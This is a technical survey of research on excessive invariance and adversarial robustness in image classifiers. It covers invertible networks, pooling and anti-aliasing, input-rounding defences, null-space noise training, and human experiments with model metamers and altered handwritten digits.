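Jacobsen and colleagues built a classifier, the fully invertible RevNet, in which every layer before the prediction is one-to-one. Each block uses half of its activations to alter the other half, a reversible step. To shrink the grid of activations, the network moves the four numbers in each 2 × 2 square into four channels, whereas a pooling layer would keep only one number. Near the end, a cosine transform rewrites each grid as its average plus a series of increasingly fine patterns. The network keeps both the average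 and the patterns, whereas ResNet-50 keeps only the average at this point.

The network therefore outputs as many numbers as it takes in, which is 150,528 for a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. A thousand of them are the scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the other 149,528 do not affect the prediction. The network discards information only at the last step, when it predicts the class from the scores alone.

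A network with no many-to-one hidden layers gave the wrong class its highest score on 29.5 per cent of ImageNet test photographs, compared with 28.7 per cent for VGG-19, 30.4 per cent for ResNet-18 and 24.7 per cent for ResNet-50. A network can therefore match the accuracy of some standard designs without many-to-one hidden layers.

Because the network can be run backwards, one can combine the scores of one image with the unused variables of another and compute the image that produces this combination. For example, a network might map (x₁, x₂) to (x₁ + x₂, x₂) and use only the first output as its score. The input (3, 1) then gives (4, 1), and (0, 10) gives (10, 10). Combining the first input's score with the second input's unused value gives (4, 10), and running the network backwards from there gives the input (−6, 10). This input has the same score as (3, 1) but is much closer to (0, 10).

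On ImageNet, the resulting pictures had exactly the same 1,000 scores as the first photograph but looked largely like the second, with occasional coloured blotches. Jacobsen and colleagues also searched for pictures that ResNet-152, an ordinary network, scores almost identically, and found the same weakness.

Removing every many-to-one hidden layer therefore does not prevent invariance-based errors. The network still contained the information that it did not use for classification. On MNIST, a second classifier that received only the unused variables misclassified 0.34 per cent of test digits, compared with 0.39 per cent for the network itself.

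An artificial task illustrates how a classifier can ignore relevant information without losing accuracy. Each input is a point in 100 dimensions that lies on a sphere of radius 1 or radius 10, and the classifier must tell which. A classifier that measures the distance from the centre with only 99 of the 100 coordinates can still be right every time on randomly drawn points. But changing the unused coordinate can move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the classifier's output. A fully invertible network trained on 500,000 such points reached 100 per cent accuracy and had this kind of weakness.

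### A loss that penalises unused information

Jacobsen and colleagues changed the training loss to make the network use more of the evidence in an image. The usual loss, cross-entropy, only rewards giving the correct label a high probability. Their independence cross-entropy loss adds a second classifier, which is trained to predict the label from the unused variables, while the network is trained to make it fail. Another term encourages the scores and the unused variables to be statistically independent.

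The reasoning relies on mutual information, written I(a; b), which measures how much knowing a reduces uncertainty about b. Let y be the label, x the image, s the scores and u the unused variables. An invertible network loses nothing, so

I(y; x) = I(y; u) + I(y; s | u),

where the last term is what s reveals about the label to someone who already knows u. If training reduces I(y; u) to zero, everything the image reveals about the label must be in the last term.

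Jacobsen and colleagues want the scores to stay informative when someone alters the images. Their theorem makes three assumptions:

- The unused variables contain no information about the label after training. The opponent's failure proves this only if the opponent would have found any such information.
- The alteration does not put new information about the label into the unused variables.
- After the alteration, knowing u does not make s more informative. This excludes cases where the two reveal the label only in combination, as when the label depends on whether two switches are in the same position.

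The theorem states that the scores then contain as much information about the label as the original images did. The proof shows only that the scores contain as much of this information as the altered images do. For example, if the alteration turned every image black, all three assumptions could hold, but the scores would contain no information about the label.

In the MNIST experiment, the new loss left the test error almost unchanged, at 0.38 per cent. In the published examples, swapping the unused variables changed a digit's style but no longer turned it into a different digit. However, the first assumption did not hold. A classifier that received only the unused variables was still right on 72.3 per cent of test digits, compared with 10 per cent for guessing, although Jacobsen and colleagues take its 27.7 per cent error as a sign that most of the information has gone.

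They also added a second clue to the training images. In one version, the position of a single pixel at the edge of the image indicated the digit. In the other, each digit had its own kind of background texture. At test time they removed the pixel or paired the textures with digits at random. The table gives the percentage of altered test images that each network misclassified.

| Network and loss | Pixel removed | Textures shuffled |
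|---|---|---|
| ResNet, ordinary loss | 73.8 | 87.8 |
| Invertible network, ordinary loss | 57.1 | 73.7 |
| Invertible network, new loss | 34.7 | 60.0 |

Removing one pixel doesn't change the digit's true label, so these are errors of excessive sensitivity. The network made them because it relied on the pixel and used the shape of the digit too little. This is clear evidence that ignoring relevant information can make a network too sensitive to a small change. But the many-to-one layers are not the cause, because the invertible network with the ordinary loss still failed on 57.1 per cent of the images. With the architecture fixed, the new loss lowered the error by 22 percentage points in the pixel test and 14 in the texture test.

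Jacobsen and colleagues tested the loss on MNIST and these altered versions of it, but did not attack the resulting networks with small adversarial perturbations.

### Small perturbations against invertible networks

Bai, Bagchi and Inouye (2020), in *Exploring Adversarial Examples via Invertible Neural Networks*, ran such attacks on a different design, based on an invertible residual network whose blocks compute x + g(x), where g has a Lipschitz constant below 1. They made the final layers invertible too, replacing the rectifier with leaky ReLU and both the average pooling and the last linear map with reflections. The network classified 90.0 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly.

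Three standard attacks, each with full access to the network, sharply reduced accuracy. The single-step fast gradient sign method reduced it to 21.0 per cent and projected gradient descent (PGD) to 7.7 per cent. Both could change each colour value by at most 8 out of 255. Carlini and Wagner's attack reduced accuracy to 7.8 per cent, and its largest change to a colour value averaged about 3.4 out of 255.

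Even with the limit on g, the network can amplify small changes. If g has a Lipschitz constant of 0.9, one block can stretch a change by a factor of up to 1.9, and ten blocks can stretch it by up to 1.9¹⁰, or about 613. A stricter limit reduces this amplification but also lowers accuracy. With a constant of 0.1, the fully invertible network classified only 65.7 per cent of unaltered images correctly. *Invertible Residual Networks* (2018) likewise reports higher errors under very strict limits. It also reports that an i-RevNet, an invertible design without this limit, matched an ordinary 164-layer ResNet with an error of 5.6 per cent.

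Bai and colleagues also looked for misclassified images by slightly changing the activations just before the final layers and running the network backwards. In one version of this attack, the images differed from the originals by 9.57 in Euclidean norm, while the activations differed by only 0.059. PGD, by contrast, changed the images by 1.52 and the activations by 23.9. The same network therefore hardly responds to some large changes and strongly amplifies some small ones, even though no two inputs produce the same activations. The ratios are only a rough guide, because Bai and colleagues do not define how they normalised the distances.

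*Mimic and Fool* applied feature matching to an i-RevNet trained on ImageNet, which turns the 150,528 numbers of a photograph into 150,528 features without collisions. The attack started from the same photograph each time and tried to imitate the features of one of 100 others, all from different classes than the first. It succeeded for 86 of the 100 targets when each colour value could change by at most 2 out of 255, for 99 when the limit was 5, and for all 100 when the limit was 10.

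The attack was designed to exploit the fact that ordinary feature extractors are not invertible, but it also worked here, so it does not need exact collisions. An invertible network can give two very different pictures similar features, and the final classifier then gives them the same label. Invertibility clearly does not make a network safe from small changes. It might still affect how easily they fool the network, since neither experiment included the same attack on a matching network with many-to-one layers.

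### Max pooling and average pooling

A less drastic change keeps the pooling layers but replaces the maximum with an average. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Vulnerability under Adversarial Attacks*, tried this after looking for the layers where attacks do the most damage. For each layer of an MNIST classifier, they trained a generator to turn that layer's activations into a natural-looking digit. They fed the activations of attacked images to these generators, then ran the generated digits through the classifier. They counted a drop in accuracy from one layer to the next as that layer's contribution to the network's vulnerability.

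In an ordinarily trained network, the largest drop, 47.4 percentage points, came at the first convolution. The two stages with max pooling accounted for 26.3 and 11.7 points. Zheng and colleagues conclude that layers that lose more information tend to be more vulnerable. The first convolution fits this conclusion poorly, because it has no pooling and, in networks of this kind, outputs many more numbers than the image contains. They suggest that it loses information by changing the format of the data, but do not measure this loss. After adversarial training, the two pooling stages accounted for only 1.1 and 1.3 points, less than the first convolution (4.9) or the first fully connected layer (2.5).

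Zheng and colleagues also checked which entry was the largest in each pooling window. A 40-step PGD attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.3, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, moved the maximum to a different entry in 40.9 per cent of windows in the first pooling layer and 18.1 per cent in the second. They infer that the attack makes max pooling drop important features.

However, moving the maximum need not change the output much. If the two largest entries are 0.50 and 0.49, lowering the first by 0.02 moves the maximum to the second entry but changes the output by only 0.01. The output of max pooling never changes by more than the largest change to any entry in the window. Random noise of the same strength would also move some maxima, but Zheng and colleagues do not report how many.

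They then trained networks with each kind of pooling, using adversarial training throughout. The table gives the percentage of attacked images that each network classified correctly. On CIFAR-10, the attack could change each colour value by at most 8 out of 255.

| Network and attack | Max pooling | Average pooling |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST network, 40 steps | 89.3 | 91.6 |
| MNIST network, 100 steps | 82.0 | 87.5 |
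| VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, 20 steps | 47.0 | 48.3 |
| VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, 100 steps | 45.7 | 47.1 |
| WideResNet on CIFAR-10, 20 steps | 53.1 | 54.7 |
| WideResNet on CIFAR-10, 100 steps | 51.7 | 52.6 |

Average pooling was better in every comparison, but by less than two points on CIFAR-10. Zheng and colleagues give one figure per setting, so chance differences between training runs may account for part of the difference. They do not report accuracy on unaltered images, so average pooling may simply have made the networks more accurate overall. The attacks were standard ones that follow the gradients of the network under attack. Neither kind of pooling blocks gradients, so the attacks had no special defence to get around. But accuracy on MNIST fell markedly when the attack was extended from 40 to 100 steps, and a longer attack might have lowered it further.

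The advantage, even if real, would not show that average pooling is safer because it loses less information. In a 2 × 2 window, max and average pooling both lose three of the four independent directions of small change, but they differ in how strongly they respond along the remaining one. A change with a Euclidean norm of 1 can move the maximum by 1 but the mean by at most 0.5. If the limit applies to each entry separately, average pooling loses this advantage, since raising all four entries by 0.1 raises both the maximum and the mean by 0.1. Later layers can also cancel the advantage by doubling their weights.

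Max pooling has in any case become less common. Matoba (2024), in *Safe Deep Neural Networks*, describes its decline from AlexNet and VGG, which relied on it heavily, to ResNets with a single max-pooling layer and vision transformers that mostly have none. Removing the layer does not stop a network from computing maxima, however, because rectifiers can do it:

max(a, b) = ½ (max(0, a − b) + max(0, b − a) + a + b).

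Networks without max pooling remain easy to fool. Liu and colleagues report that the fast gradient sign method lowered the ImageNet accuracy of ViT-Small, a vision transformer with no max pooling, from 74.2 to 13.8 per cent.

### Blurring before shrinking the grid

Any layer that skips positions, such as pooling with a step of two, can also turn fine patterns into false coarse ones, an effect called aliasing. If a layer keeps every second entry of the strip 1 0 1 0 1 0, it gets 1 1 1. If the strip shifts by one position, it gets 0 0 0. One remedy is to blur the strip first, replacing each entry with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's. Both versions then become ½ everywhere except at the ends, so away from the ends the shift no longer changes the layer's output.

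The blur changes which directions the layer loses but not how many, because the output has half as many entries as the input either way. Without the blur, the layer ignores any change to the skipped entries, and a perturbation that alternates between +0.1 and −0.1 comes out as a uniform +0.1. With the blur, the alternating perturbation disappears, and a change to a skipped entry affects both of its neighbours. The layer becomes less sensitive to fine patterns by discarding them, and can use the freed directions for coarser ones.

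Zhang (2019) proposed this kind of blur in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*. For max pooling, the network takes the maximum at every position, blurs the result, and then skips entries. Zhang found that blurring made predictions more stable under small shifts and improved accuracy on ImageNet. Stability under ordinary shifts is a weaker property than resistance to an attacker who chooses the worst possible change.

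Grabinski and colleagues (2022) combined adversarial training with a stricter filter, which removes every pattern too fine for the smaller grid to represent. They trained with single-step attacks. This takes little computation but can fail suddenly, leaving the network resistant to single-step attacks but vulnerable to attacks with more steps. They reported that their filter prevented this failure. The benefit depends on adversarial training as well as on the filter.

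### Defences that discard information

Blurring is a mild form of a more general strategy, which is to protect a network by discarding perturbations before it can respond to them. Some defences first pass each image through a many-to-one step, such as JPEG compression or rounding to fewer brightness levels. The aim is for this step to give the same output for the attacked image as for the original.

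A defence that rounds each brightness value to the nearest tenth can remove a small perturbation, but it can also enlarge one. A change from 0.52 to 0.54 disappears because both values become 0.5, whereas a change from 0.54 to 0.56 becomes a change from 0.5 to 0.6, which is five times as large.

Suppose an attacker raises every pixel by 0.03, and the original values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.9. About 30 per cent of the pixels cross a rounding boundary, and their rounded values rise by 0.1. The average rise is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, the same as without rounding. If the network's score depends on thousands of pixels, the attack has nearly its full effect even though rounding erases the change to most of them. Rounding is a much better defence on MNIST, where most pixels are almost black or almost white, because a change of 0.03 to a pixel at 0 never crosses a boundary.

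Rounding can also make a network look safer than it is. The rounded output is constant between boundaries, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and a gradient-based attack has no direction to follow. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed how to get around this with an attack that applies the defence when computing the prediction but replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For rounding and JPEG compression, the attack computes the gradient as if the defence left the picture unchanged.

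They used this method, and averaged over any random choices in the defence, to attack a set of input transformations that other researchers had proposed as defences for ImageNet. The strongest of these defences fell to zero accuracy at the smallest perturbation size its designers had considered. The earlier, more favourable results had come from attacks that were not adapted to the defence. A many-to-one step protects a network only against the perturbations it discards, and an attacker who takes the step into account can choose others.

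### Training vision transformers with null-space noise

Liu and colleagues tried to make a network more robust by increasing the range of changes it ignores. Changes in the exact null space of a vision transformer's patch map already have no effect on the prediction, so they looked for further changes to the activations after that map. They measured how far adding a fixed noise vector v to these activations moves the network's output probabilities, on average over many images. If the average is at most ε, they call v part of the ε-approximate null space.

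They first checked that such vectors exist. Starting from random noise, they adjusted one vector over about 9,500 training images so that it hardly affected the scores, while a second term kept it from shrinking to zero. The vector also had little effect on the predictions for about 4,000 new images. Shuffling its entries, which keeps its size the same, made the predictions much worse. The network therefore tolerates large changes in particular directions, but not all changes of that size.

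Every 40 training steps, the method starts with a large noise vector and adjusts it until its average effect on the output falls below ε = 0.03. It then adds this vector to the activations and trains the transformer to classify the images correctly anyway. Training lasted at most one pass through ImageNet. The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly. It compares ViT-Small trained this way with adversarial training, including TRADES, a version that also rewards accuracy on unaltered images.

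| Further training of ViT-Small | Unaltered images | Fast gradient sign method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2 | 13.8 |
| Null-space noise | 77.5 | 26.0 |
| Adversarial training | 70.5 | 39.4 |
| TRADES | 74.0 | 38.9 |

Null-space noise nearly doubled accuracy under attack, but adversarial training raised it by about twice as much. Null-space noise did better on unaltered images and on ImageNet-C, a set of images with noise, blur, fog and similar corruptions.

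The gain was also smaller against a stronger attack. For the larger ViT-Base, accuracy rose from 25.7 to 36.5 per cent under the fast gradient sign method, but only from 12.5 to 14.2 per cent under Carlini and Wagner's attack. For a version of ViT-Base that had already had a form of adversarial training, accuracy rose only from 48.8 to 49.0 per cent under the first attack and stayed at 23.6 per cent under the second.

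As a control, Liu and colleagues repeated the training with random noise instead of the learned null-space vectors. At the same ε, accuracy under the fast gradient sign method rose to 23.2 per cent, a gain more than three quarters as large as that from null-space noise. The choice of direction therefore accounted for only a small part of the gain against this attack. It mattered more in some other tests, such as recognising sketches, where accuracy was 25.7 per cent with null-space noise and 14.8 per cent with random noise.

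As training progressed, the network tolerated larger noise vectors and scored higher on the robustness tests. Liu and colleagues take this as support for their idea that a larger approximate null space makes a network more robust. But the training directly rewards tolerance of this noise, so the tolerance and the robustness scores would both rise even if one did not cause the other. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that ignoring more directions makes a network more sensitive in general.

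### Nullity and robustness

If lost directions caused sensitivity to small changes, networks with a higher nullity should be easier to attack. In 2026, Ozbulak and colleagues listed a large-scale test of this relationship as future work. Badger's comparison of autoencoders cannot replace that test because it changed both depth and width.

The patch map of ViT-Small turns at least 768 numbers into 384, so its nullity is at least 384 however the model is trained. Yet the model's accuracy under the fast gradient sign method ranged from 13.8 to 39.4 per cent depending on the training, so the nullity that comes from a layer's shape cannot account for these differences. Nullity might still correlate with robustness across many architectures, but a test of this would have to control for size, training data and accuracy.

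Besides weight decay, Ozbulak and colleagues suggest spectral normalisation and structured pruning as ways to reduce nullity, but neither reliably does so. Spectral normalisation divides a weight matrix by its largest singular value, which limits how far the matrix can stretch a change. This division leaves the null space unchanged, so if the method makes a network more robust, lower nullity is not the reason. Structured pruning removes whole units, which can raise a layer's nullity because a null vector has fewer conditions to meet when the layer has fewer outputs. The next layer then has fewer inputs, however, and may have a smaller null space.

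Two other lines of research examine what information networks keep after adversarial training. *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis* (2021) tried to reconstruct CIFAR-10 pictures from the activations of a late block in ResNet-18. Reconstructions from adversarially trained networks were closer to the originals than those from a standard network. Their quality was highest when the training attacks were of moderate strength and declined slowly with stronger attacks, but stayed well above the standard network's. This does not prove that the standard network had lost more information, because the block has more activations (8,192) than a picture has pixel values (3,072), and a picture can be hard to reconstruct even when its activations still determine it.

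*On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (2023) examined how adversarial perturbations affect the way networks group images. Late in ordinary training, the final activations of all training images in a class gather close to a single point, so each class becomes a set of approximate collisions. The points for different classes spread out evenly. In standard networks, small adversarial perturbations broke up this arrangement, and targeted attacks made the activations jump towards the points of other classes. In adversarially trained networks, unaltered and attacked images formed the same arrangement, though less tightly. These networks resist attacks partly by giving an image and its slightly altered versions similar activations. The activations can also stay similar when a change alters the image's true label.

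## Experiments with human judges

It is useful for a layer to give the same activations for two photographs of a cup in different light, but the layer is too invariant if it also gives them for a photograph of a dog. Researchers cannot tell these cases apart from the activations alone, so they have to ask people whether the true label has changed.

Experimenters can ask people whether two pictures look the same, or what each picture shows. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) asked the second question in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. A network trained only to name objects does not need to keep the colour of a cup, so it could fail a same-or-different test even if it kept everything people use to recognise cups. Recognition is also the easier test for a network to pass, because people who cannot recognise a metamer at all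 can certainly tell it from the original.

### Making metamers for vision and hearing

Feather and colleagues recorded the activations A of a natural image or sound at a chosen stage of a network. They then took white noise, with activations A′ at that stage, and adjusted it by gradient descent to reduce

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖.

The search ran for 24,000 steps, and the largest permitted step halved every 3,000 steps. If the chosen stage ended in a rectifier, the gradient was zero for every inactive unit. This made matching difficult, so the researchers treated that gradient as 1 during the search. In networks with skip connections, they matched only stages where all branches meet, so that no information could bypass the matched activations.

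The resulting metamer is an approximate collision. Its activations had to match the original's better than chance on three measures, with chance estimated from a million random pairs of training examples. The network also had to give the metamer and the original the same label.

The vision experiments used 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories such as bear, bottle and truck. A picture appeared for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and the participant clicked on one of 16 icons. Each participant saw each photograph only once, either unaltered or as a metamer from one stage, so seeing one version could not help with another. The analysis covered 270 people in 12 online experiments. Random guessing would be correct 6.25 per cent of the time.

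The hearing networks converted sound into a cochleagram, a picture of the loudness in each frequency band over time, and then processed it with convolutional layers. In six experiments, 120 people heard two-second clips of speech and typed the word in the middle, choosing from 793 words.

### Recognition by layer

Metamers from the early stages of most networks closely resembled the originals, and people recognised them. Recognition fell at later stages and was close to chance at the last ones, although the networks still classified the metamers as accurately as the natural pictures. Many late-stage metamers looked like noise, and people's wrong answers had no detectable pattern. Feather and colleagues found this decline in all ten standard vision networks and both standard hearing networks they tested.

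The result held across several kinds of training. Five of the ten vision networks had learned from larger datasets. Their sources include CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions. Four others had learned without labels, by giving similar activations to different crops of the same picture. Their late-stage metamers were just as hard to recognise, though some of these networks produced more recognisable metamers at intermediate stages. Training on pictures with altered textures, which makes networks rely more on shape, did not help either.

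Feather and colleagues also tested each network's metamers on the other networks. If recognising objects required a network to ignore the details that differ between a metamer and its original, other networks trained on the same task should ignore them too and classify the metamer correctly. However, other networks generally misclassified late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet-50. Across 219 stages of the vision networks, people tended to recognise the same metamers that other networks classified correctly. Much of the mismatch between networks and people therefore comes from invariances specific to individual networks.

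Individual people might have peculiar invariances too, but nobody can measure human brain activity precisely enough to make metamers from it in this way. Feather and colleagues reply that such invariances are at least not inevitable in a recognition system, because some changes to training and architecture reduced them.

### Adversarial training and anti-aliasing

Adversarial training was one of these changes. Learning to ignore small perturbations does not necessarily remove the invariances that people lack, but in practice it seems to remove some of them. Both people and other networks recognised metamers from all five adversarially trained vision networks in the first comparison better than metamers from standard networks. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not have this benefit.

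In the hearing networks, adversarial training on the sound wave made metamers easier to recognise in four of five comparisons, and adversarial training on the cochleagram helped more. Metamers from the last stages were still harder to recognise than natural images or sounds in every network.

Greater resistance to attack did not by itself make metamers more recognisable. Across 26 vision networks, resistance and recognisability had a correlation of 0.73, but this came mostly from the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant.

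The comparison most relevant to pooling used two modified versions of AlexNet. One had filters that reduced aliasing where the network shrinks its grid. The other began with fixed filters modelled on the brain's primary visual cortex and had noise added to their responses during training. The two resisted attacks about equally well, and both did better than the standard AlexNet. However, people recognised metamers from the anti-aliased network's intermediate stages much more often, and those from its last stages slightly more often. The way a network shrinks its grid therefore affects which differences it loses at intermediate stages, but does not account for the mismatch with people at the last stages.

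### Matching several networks at once

If many invariances are specific to a single network, matching several networks at once should produce metamers that are easier to recognise. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (Lukas, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) tested this by switching to a different network every ten steps of the search. One group had four convolutional networks, and another had four vision transformers.

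They did not test recognition with people. They measured the share of metamers that about 25 other networks classified correctly, and justified this by the close agreement between people and networks in the earlier study. Late-stage metamers from the convolutional group remained recognisable by this measure. They report an average of 42 per cent, whereas most of their previous experiments had stayed below 20. Standard transformers did not benefit in the same way. Adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking pictures that other networks often misclassified.

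The gain has two possible explanations. Matching several networks may cancel the peculiarities of each, as Lukas and colleagues argue, but it also adds conditions that the metamer must meet. A metamer with less freedom tends to resemble the original more closely, even if neither layer is peculiar. Comparing the group with a single network with as many activations would help separate the two effects.

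### Letting people's answers guide the search

These methods begin with a network's metamers and then test whether people can recognise them. In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) instead searched for changes that people cannot see, by altering a natural photograph along directions defined by an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Eight participants looked at a fixed point while the original and the altered picture appeared to one side, followed by a repeat of one of them. They then said which picture had been repeated. The change became smaller after two correct answers in a row and larger after a mistake, so the search settled near the limit of what each person could detect.

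The directions came from the network's first convolution, third stage and final average pooling. At each depth, Kamao and colleagues used sums of products of filter responses over the whole picture, which describe texture but not position. Changes based on the first convolution had to be larger before people noticed them. The units at the three depths are hard to compare, but four measures of the difference between the pictures themselves gave the same overall result.

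This result is compatible with that of Feather and colleagues, who found the worst mismatch in late layers, because the two studies measure opposite failures. Feather and colleagues looked for changes that people see but that leave a network's activations unchanged, while Kamao and colleagues looked for changes that alter the activations but that people miss. A network can be too sensitive in its first layers and too invariant in its last ones. Kamao and colleagues tested few people, one network and only texture-like changes, so their study does not establish this as a general pattern.

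### Handwritten digits that change class

The metamer studies allow changes of any size. Tramèr and colleagues asked whether invariance also causes errors when changes stay within the small limits that researchers use to test robustness. They chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which networks resisted fairly large perturbations.

Their automated method takes a test digit and looks for the closest training digit of a different class, after small shifts and rotations. It then changes the test digit to make it more like the training digit. One version can change a few pixels by any amount, while the other can change every pixel, but only up to a maximum-norm limit. They also made 50 examples by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

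Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unmodified. They all agreed on 98 of the 100 unmodified digits used in the study. The table gives the share of modified digits for which at least 70 per cent of judges agreed on a new label.

| Permitted change | Automated | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| A few pixels, by any amount | 55% | Not reported |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
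| Every pixel, by up to 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The successful examples in the first row had a median of 25 changed pixels out of 784. A limit of 0.4 is enough to fade a white stroke to 0.6 and draw a new grey one at 0.4. The large gap between the automated and hand-made examples in the last row shows that the automated search missed many possible changes of class.

Tramèr and colleagues then compared several networks' classifications with the new human labels, using only digits whose label had changed. The figures below are the percentages that matched. On unmodified digits, every network's classifications matched the human labels 99 per cent of the time.

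| Network | A few pixels | Up to 0.3 | Up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 without a defence | 80 | 33 | 51 |
| Adversarial training, maximum norm 0.3 | 56 | 0 | 16 |
| Adversarial training, Euclidean norm 2 | 27 | 5 | 19 |
| Binary-ABS, a defence that works on black-and-white pixels | 47 | 0 | 8 |

The undefended network did best in every column but still failed often. Each percentage is based on a few dozen images or fewer, so small differences between the defended networks mean little. Some of the changes were also larger than those a network was trained to withstand.

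### When a guarantee forces an error

For one of the networks, a mathematical proof showed that the prediction on 87 per cent of test digits was correct and would stay the same for every image within a maximum-norm distance of 0.4 from the original. If a person turns a 3 covered by this guarantee into a 5 within that limit, the network must still classify the new image as a 3, which is now wrong. The proof is valid, but it assumes that every image within the limit keeps its original label.

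On the 100 automated examples at this limit, the network gave the original label 96 times. Its labels matched the human labels on 60 per cent of these examples according to the paper's introduction, and on 63 per cent according to its results section. On the hand-made examples they matched on 12 per cent, about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits. People had kept the original label on 63 per cent of the automated examples and 12 per cent of the hand-made ones, so a network that hardly ever changes its output would be expected to match them at about these rates.

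A norm ball around x is the set of all images within a given distance of x. If the ball contains an image that people assign to another class, a network that is correct at x and constant throughout the ball must make an invariance-based error.

### The trade-off and its condition

A classifier that labels every image "3" resists every small perturbation but misses every real change of class. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) use this as an extreme case in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, an earlier version of the digit study. They also note that oversensitivity to small perturbations and insensitivity to real changes are independent in linear maps, so a trade-off between them needs an additional condition.

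Tramèr and colleagues identify the condition as a mismatch between the norm and human perception. A distance would match perception if every image were closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class, which is not true of ordinary norms.

For example, suppose the true class is the sign of a, and b is irrelevant. Starting from (0.3, 0), the point (−0.01, 0) belongs to the other class and is only 0.31 away in the maximum norm, while (0.3, 2) belongs to the same class but is 2 away. Suppose also that training requires a constant answer within a fixed distance of the starting point. No single distance rules out errors at both of the other points. With a distance of 0.2, the network may still react wrongly to b and misclassify (0.3, 2), and with a distance of 0.5, it must misclassify (−0.01, 0).

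A classifier that uses only the sign of a makes neither error. The argument therefore concerns what training with a fixed norm can guarantee, and does not prove that every classifier must fail in one of the two ways. Replacing the norm with a distance that matched perception perfectly would require finding one, which is as hard as solving the classification task, because one could then keep a single labelled example of each class and give every new image the label of the closest example.

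Tramèr and colleagues trained networks to resist changes up to maximum-norm limits from 0 to 0.4, and the networks agreed with people less often on the altered digits as the limit rose. Even networks trained for limits below 0.1 were more vulnerable to these changes than an undefended one. A network trained for a limit of 0.2 was too invariant to changes of 0.3 or more. The earlier argument implies errors only for changes within the training limit, so the errors on larger changes are an empirical finding about MNIST.

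Excessive invariance can go unnoticed in ordinary tests because datasets are tidier than the tasks they represent. MNIST digits are centred and upright, and the dataset contains few images like the altered ones. Tramèr and colleagues describe a simple task in which the sign of one number, always ½ or −½, determines the true label. In the cleaned-up dataset, a second number, 1 or −1, nearly always has the same sign. A classifier that uses only the second number is accurate and withstands changes of up to 0.99, but a change of just over ½ to the first number changes the true label but not the prediction.

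Varying the irrelevant features during training should discourage such shortcuts. When Tramèr and colleagues added small rotations and shifts to adversarial training, the networks agreed with people more often, but those trained with large perturbation limits still did worse than an undefended network. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports that a convolutional network became relatively robust to both kinds of adversarial example when trained on them together, but not when trained on one after the other. That study used human labels because it found that the earlier automated method's labels were often wrong.

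The same mismatch exists for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changing each colour value by at most 16 out of 255 made a cat look like a patterned shower curtain, another ImageNet class. In another experiment, changes of up to 25 out of 255 reliably misled people who labelled CIFAR-10 pictures. Some defences for CIFAR-10 aim to keep predictions constant under changes of up to 32 out of 255, which may be too much. The more common limit of 8 is well below these values, though this does not prove it safe for every picture.

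### Why adversarial training seems to have opposite effects

Adversarial training made metamers easier for people to recognise but made digit classifiers worse at detecting real changes of class. These results are compatible because the experiments measured different things. Feather and colleagues matched all the activations at one stage of the network and let the picture change without limit. Tramèr and colleagues kept the picture close to the original and required only the same predicted label, which is a much weaker condition. A network's hidden layers can therefore keep more of the information people use, even if the network still draws the boundary between two classes in the wrong place.

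The limits on the size of the changes also differed. Feather and colleagues' ResNet-50 networks were trained against pixel changes of up to 4 or 8 out of 255, or against changes with a Euclidean norm of up to 3. Changes within these limits leave most objects in a photograph recognisable. By comparison, a limit of 0.4 on MNIST corresponds to 102 out of 255.

### Invariance from training and from layers

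In Tramèr and colleagues' comparison of training limits, training with a larger limit made the networks more invariant. Collisions in a many-to-one layer can also arise without training. Jacobsen and colleagues' 2019 paper describes a digit classifier that first turns every pixel below 0.5 black and every other pixel white. This step removes most small perturbations on MNIST, but it can also turn a picture that people read as a 1 and another that they read as a 4 into the same black-and-white image. For example, it erases the extra strokes of the 4 if they are grey at 0.45.

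Only a change to the first step can correct this error. But if training has merely moved a class boundary too far, different training data or a smaller limit can move it back without changing the layers.

In the metamer experiments, adversarial training changed the metamers of networks with a fixed architecture, and changing the architecture by adding anti-aliasing filters also changed them. With either change, people still recognised late-stage metamers less well than natural images. Excessive invariance can also arise in invertible classifiers, which have no many-to-one hidden layers, so unrecognisable metamers are not evidence that pooling or rectifiers caused the problem.

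### Are metamers too unnatural to matter?

Networks learn from natural pictures, so their behaviour on optimised noise may not predict much about their behaviour in ordinary use. Feather and colleagues accept part of this objection. Many different functions fit the training data equally well, so it is not surprising that those functions disagree on other inputs.

The starting point of the search also affects what metamers look like. For a linear layer, gradient descent leaves the null-space part of the starting noise unchanged, because changing it would not improve the match, so the metamer keeps some of that noise. This is unlikely to explain why people failed to recognise late-stage metamers, since the starting noise was faint, with a standard deviation of 5 per cent of the brightness range. Feather and colleagues also tried other search settings, and recognition remained poor. When they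 rewarded smooth pictures during the search, metamers from a standard AlexNet became easier to recognise, but were still harder to recognise than those from an adversarially trained AlexNet.

The objection is weaker for the digits, because people can read them easily and they lie close to real examples. However, an altered digit is still constructed deliberately.

Another approach restricts the search to pictures that look natural. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) did this with an image generator trained on natural pictures. They started with an image that strongly activated one output unit of a ResNet-50, such as the unit for "cup", and searched for images that kept this unit active but differed as much as possible from the first image at an earlier stage. The images changed mainly in brightness and contrast when the search maximized the difference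 in pixels, in texture when it maximized the difference at a middle layer, and in pose when it did so at a late layer.

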